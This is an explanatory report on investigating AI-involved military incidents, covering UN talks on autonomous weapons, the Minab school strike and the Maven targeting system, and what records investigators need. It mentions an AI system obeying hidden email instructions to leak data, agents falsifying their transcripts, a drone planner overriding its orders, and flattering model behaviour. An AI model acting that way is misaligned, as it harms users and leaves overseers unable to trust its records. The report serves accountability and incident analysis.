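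The dispute over requiring explanations depends partly on how closely the tests match the conditions of use. If they match closely, good test results may be enough. If the weapon will search for its own targets in unfamiliar places, someone needs to know what drives its choices to judge whether the results still apply. The case for requiring explanations is stronger for a loitering munition than for a missile that follows a target chosen by a person. A requirement meant only for investigations could be narrower, with the weapon keeping the records someone would need to explain its actions later rather than producing explanations in combat.

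Türk's wording does not settle this dispute. He wants to prohibit systems that people cannot adequately understand, predict "or" control, so it is unclear whether the ban would cover a weapon that its users can predict but not understand.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have not yet agreed on binding rules for autonomous weapons, though they have discussed these weapons for more than ten years under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The treaty's review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on the word "develop"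 because some delegations objected to "negotiate".

About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The United States had proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). The talks are supposed to run by consensus, so a few opponents can greatly affect the result. In October, 163 states had voted for a UN resolution calling for negotiations. The New Arab's *Guterres urges legally binding restrictions on 'killer robots' and autonomous weapons* lists only five against: the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea.

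The ICRC regretted the outcome and repeated its call for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people. The expert group had earlier adopted a non-binding principle that humans remain responsible because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and for now this is the closest thing to an agreed rule.

A treaty might not cover the systems most likely to come up in an inquiry. The talks concern weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The reconnaissance drone carries no weapon, and a human decided to fire the artillery. Targeting software that recommends a building for an officer to approve also leaves the decision to a human.

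### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), two US Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Military Times reports at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

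Two officials told Stewart and Ali, in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, that within days US military investigators thought American forces were probably responsible. By 11 March, Turse's *Pentagon Report* (2026) attributed the strike to a US "targeting error". Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced a formal investigation by a general from outside Central Command (Centcom), which had carried out the attack. He promised to share the truth once the Pentagon had it, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026).

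Members of Congress asked about AI almost immediately. More than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon on 12 March, a few days after 46 Democratic senators sent a similar letter. According to Military Times, the House members asked whether AI, including the Maven Smart System, had identified the school as a target. If so, they asked, "did a human verify the accuracy of this target?"

Most of what is publicly known about the answer comes from unnamed officials. The school building had once been part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces. Sources told CNN that Centcom had created the coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Satellite images examined by the Los Angeles Times appear to show that walls separated the school from the base by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football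 pitch and play markings. The school had a website.

At least one American analyst had recorded changes to the site as early as 2019, but in a system not connected to the main database used for targeting. The site therefore went into Maven as a Revolutionary Guard facility and became one of the recommended targets for the first day of the war.

If someone had asked why Maven recommended the building, the answer might have been that it was a naval facility of the Revolutionary Guard. That explanation could have been faithful, since the classification probably helped produce the recommendation. It would also have been plausible, but wrong about what the building was. An officer could have discovered the mistake only by checking the building itself, for instance in a recent image.

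### Humans or AI?

Former military officials told Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame for the strike, because people had maintained the outdated data. Ihor Matviyuk, director of a Ukrainian drone company, also thought the strike was a targeting failure rather than an AI malfunction, although he had no inside knowledge. Palantir, which makes Maven, denies responsibility for the underlying data and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

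Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told the Los Angeles Times that some Centcom staff had relied too much on Maven and had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information. It is unclear why they expected this. Preparing lists of proposed targets had taken hours in earlier conflicts, but much of that work took several minutes with Maven. The government wanted an overwhelming first attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

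The Pentagon had also cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, and Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. None of the remaining specialists reviewed the school. Such reviews were not mandatory, and it is uncertain whether a review would have caught the mistake.

Whether humans or AI caused a disaster is therefore a poor question for an inquiry, because software can work as its makers intended and still contribute if its users wrongly believe that it checks something. An investigator can ask more precise questions by changing one factor at a time. If he corrected the database entry and ran Maven again, the school would presumably disappear from the recommendations, which would confirm that the outdated entry mattered. To find out whether the software mattered, he would have to keep the outdated entry and give analysts the same list without Maven, with as many hours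 as they used to have. If they usually caught the mistake, the faster process helped cause the strike. Otherwise, the software made little difference. No public account mentions such an experiment.

According to Military Times, Maven uses Anthropic's language model Claude to rank targets by importance, and drafts a legal justification for each strike. Such a justification does not show why a target ranked highly, and one written for the school would presumably have been based on the same false classification.

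In September 2026, a UN fact-finding mission reached a legal conclusion without settling any of this. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission also found that the United States had not done all it could to check whether the building was a military target, the Los Angeles Times reports. People had to check the building regardless of why the software recommended it. The mission's report is not binding, but it could support later court cases.

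The Pentagon appears not to have published its own findings by early December. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported, citing sources, that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest. The official position was still that the investigation was ongoing, with "no updates to announce at this time".

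Congress has tried to force the Pentagon to release its investigation. ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds* (2026) reports that in June, senators sought to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted it. A defence bill in the House would require the Pentagon to give the final report to a committee within 30 days of completing it, but the 30 days would not start while the Pentagon maintained that the investigation was unfinished.

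The public account of AI's part in the strike therefore comes from anonymous sources who described an unreleased report. They had direct knowledge of the investigation, and much of what they said about the data matches satellite images that anyone can buy. The claim that staff relied too much on Maven is harder to check, because it depends on what they saw on their screens and what they thought it meant.

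### Knowing that AI was involved

Investigators must know that an AI system was involved before they can ask why it acted. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, writes that the Pentagon was asked about 2024 strikes in Iraq that had reportedly used AI and killed civilians, and replied that it was not possible to determine whether AI had been used.

Hehir's article argues for binding rules and does not give the Pentagon's exact words or the question it was answering. The reply could mean that nobody kept the records, that the records did not mention AI, or that officials were unsure what counted as using it. Any of these would prevent an inquiry from examining the system's reasons. If the report is accurate, the first question Congress asked about Minab is one that the United States could not answer about those strikes.

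The record should list every program that handled the target, what each received and produced, and who accepted the result. A box marked "AI used: yes/no" would not be enough. One program might have sharpened a satellite image, another labelled a building in it, a third moved the building up the target list and a fourth suggested a weapon. If an officer ticked "yes" because of the sharpened image, the inquiry would learn almost nothing about what the programs did.

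### What to record

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) has the most detailed proposal for civilian systems. It matches possible causes of an incident to the information that would reveal them. The table below adapts the idea to the drone.

| Record | Question it answers | What it could show about the drone |
|---|---|---|
| List of programs involved | Did AI contribute, and at which stage? | Image software scored the roof and a language model planned the detour |
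| Sensor input | What did the system have to work with? | A water tank in low evening light, with a position 80 metres off |
| Model and software version | Which system made the decision? | The army had installed an update two days earlier |
| Settings | How was the system configured? | Inspect if the threat score is above 0.8 |
| Orders, stored files and results from tools | What else could have influenced it? | An old intelligence report on the building |
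| Reasoning text | What reasons did the planner write down? | "Unmapped structure. Inspect it before continuing" |
| Commands and actual movements | Did the drone do what the planner ordered? | The planner ordered one circle, and the drone flew one |
| The operator's screen and responses | What did people know, and when? | The message appeared without the score or the image |

Some of these records mainly help investigators reconstruct the incident. The software version, settings and random seed (the starting number from which a program generates its random choices) explain little by themselves, but without them an investigator cannot be sure that a rerun uses the same system that flew. The investigator also needs the sensor input exactly as the image software received it. If the army stores only compressed video, it may lack the small details that raised the score, and the rerun would then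 produce a lower one.

Suppose the drone's records survive. At 14:02:31, the image software gives the roof a score of 0.91. Nine seconds later, the operator's screen displays "checking possible threat". At 14:03:20, he tells the artillery unit that there is a threat at the building, and at 14:03:50, it fires. At 14:04:05, the software finishes processing images taken from the far side of the roof just before the shells landed, and the score falls to 0.34.

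The inquiry can establish much from these records without knowing the drone's motive. The message was accurate, because the drone was still checking. The operator reported a possible threat as a threat, and if he had waited another 45 seconds, he would have had a reason not to report one. The army had also given him a screen that did not display the score.

The inquiry still needs to know why a harmless roof scored 0.91. An investigator reruns the stored images and gets the same score. When he puts the same water tank on a familiar roof, the score drops to 0.45, so much of the original score came from the roof being unfamiliar. He then finds in the supplier's test reports that unfamiliar roofs had caused false alarms in 40 of 200 test flights. The supplier therefore had reason to know about the fault. Either it has to explain why it didn't warn the army, or the inquiry has to ask why its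 warning never reached the operator.

The records cannot show what the operator believed when he passed on the message. He may have misread it or thought the drone reported only confirmed threats. Some Centcom staff reportedly held a similar belief about Maven, thinking it would flag outdated data. An investigator can ask the operator, read his training materials and check whether other operators misunderstood the message in the same way. If many did, the fault probably lies in the training or the design of the message.

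The confidence a system displays also affects what its users had reason to know. According to Military Times, an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25% of the time in real conditions in 2021, but rated its own confidence at 90%. An officer who saw only the 90% figure would have had a reason to trust the target, even though the test results would have been a strong reason not to. The inquiry therefore needs to establish both what was on the screen and what the officer already knew about the system.

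### A framework for agent incidents

Ezell and colleagues group the causes of an incident into three categories. System factors are choices in training and design, such as a reward for novelty. Contextual factors are conditions during the incident, such as a false position reading or an ambiguous order. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent used its information, though the term does not imply a human-like mind. The categories can overlap, and an incident usually has several causes.

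Cognitive errors can occur at four points. An agent may fail to notice something, fail to understand what it means, choose badly between its options, or carry out a good choice badly. In the drone's case, the planner might have overlooked the line in its orders that forbade detours. It might have read the line and taken it to apply only to populated areas. It might have understood the line and decided a threat was more important. Or it might have decided to stay on the road and sent the wrong coordinates to the flight controller. Clearer wording would help if the planner misunderstood the line, but would do little if the planner knowingly overrode it.

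The framework draws on aviation, where investigators trace an accident from the pilot's mistake back to supervision and company practices. An inquiry that uses it has to explain what led to the agent's error. The planner may have misunderstood its orders because the army had tested it only on orders written in a different style.

Ezell and colleagues use a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, to show why an inquiry needs detailed records. Hidden instructions in a malicious email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. The public information does not show whether the assistant mistook the instructions for its user's request, or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. An investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's written reasoning to decide between these explanations.

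Public databases of AI incidents rarely contain such records, because they rely on news reports and voluntary submissions. A database might therefore list two car crashes under the same cause even though one car braked unexpectedly and the other misread a stop sign. If an army recorded drone incidents in the same way, it would list every cause in this case as "left route without orders".

The framework produces hypotheses, which the investigator still has to test. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that even developers may be unsure what caused an incident. After a 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, for example, OpenAI could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might together have produced the effect. The framework is also designed for civilian agents and does not cover enemy interference, classified data or hardware that explodes.

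### Recorders and how long to keep records

Aircraft carry recorders because the people and equipment that could explain a crash may not survive it. In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an equivalent device, called an ethical black box. IEEE 7001, an engineering standard for transparency in autonomous systems, treats the needs of accident investigators separately from those of users. One explanation is unlikely to serve both an operator, who wants a short message he can read in combat, and an investigator, who wants the raw data behind it.

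The drone should not be able to edit its own recorder. In the Hugging Face attack, agents falsified entries in some of their transcripts. A language-model planner with access to its log files could also alter them, deliberately or by mistake. The recorder could also transmit a fingerprint of each file, a short number computed from the whole file. If anyone later changed the file, its fingerprint would no longer match the one transmitted.

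Video of a two-hour flight, recorded at 8 megabits a second, takes up about 7 gigabytes, which fits on a small memory card. A fleet of thousands would produce far more data, and the army would have to decide what to delete.

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep full logs for a standard initial period, and longer if there is something to investigate or if the agent works in a setting where incidents are likely or could be severe. They cite Anthropic, which in 2025 kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a violation of its rules. Some customers can arrange for AI companies to store nothing.

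A 30-day limit would be too short for many military incidents. If relatives of the family in the building reached an investigator six weeks after the attack, the data would already have been deleted. The army could reduce this risk by keeping the records of any mission that led to an attack, even if no one has reported harm, and by suspending deletion as soon as someone does.

### Obstacles to an inquiry

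Even a good recorder may be lost. A drone can crash in enemy territory, and a loitering munition destroys itself when it attacks. The US Army reportedly has plans for hacking agents that erase themselves, which would deliberately remove the evidence. Before impact, a weapon could transmit the image it based its decision on, the scores and the software version, which need much less bandwidth than video. But jamming could block the transmission, and transmitting might reveal the weapon's position. An army may accept losing the record on some missions, but it should recognise beforehand that it will be unable to explain what the weapon did.

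The system may also change before anyone examines it. After the Minab strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. These may prevent similar mistakes, and a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that they had already caught some. But an investigator who tested the new version on the school's outdated record might see a warning that no officer saw in February. The investigator would need preserved copies of the February version and of the database as it stood then.

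Contractors may control much of what an investigator needs. If Military Times' description of Maven is right, the data come from the armed forces, the targeting platform from Palantir and the language model from Anthropic. An investigator asking why the school ranked highly might need all three organisations to cooperate. Palantir employees also keep the software running inside secure military facilities, so the investigator might have to rely on them to examine their own company's product. Ezell and colleagues suggest giving investigators supervised access to the system, on site if necessary. An army would do best to write this access into the contract, along with a duty to preserve old versions, because the supplier has reasons to refuse after a disaster.

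The contract may not settle who was supposed to check the data, either. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told the Los Angeles Times that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the information fed into Maven. They added that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from what the contract provides. An inquiry therefore has to compare the contract with what officers did and what their trainers taught them.

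Secrecy limits what outsiders can learn even from a finished inquiry. A separate US Army investigation examined an Iranian drone attack that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait on 1 March 2026. The Army blanked out more than 50 of the report's nearly 400 pages, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). The report's conclusion that the Army had made "every effort" to prevent casualties conflicts with some soldiers' sworn statements, which described shortcomings in the port's security.

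The Kuwait inquiry, which did not concern AI, shows how the purpose of an investigation limits its findings. WSOC-TV's *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* reports that, according to an official who spoke to the Associated Press, investigators had set out to determine the facts of the attack, and looking for wrongdoing would have required a different approach. If an inquiry into the drone were also limited to what happened, investigators might accurately reconstruct the detour, the message and the artillery fire without ever asking who had read the supplier's test reports.
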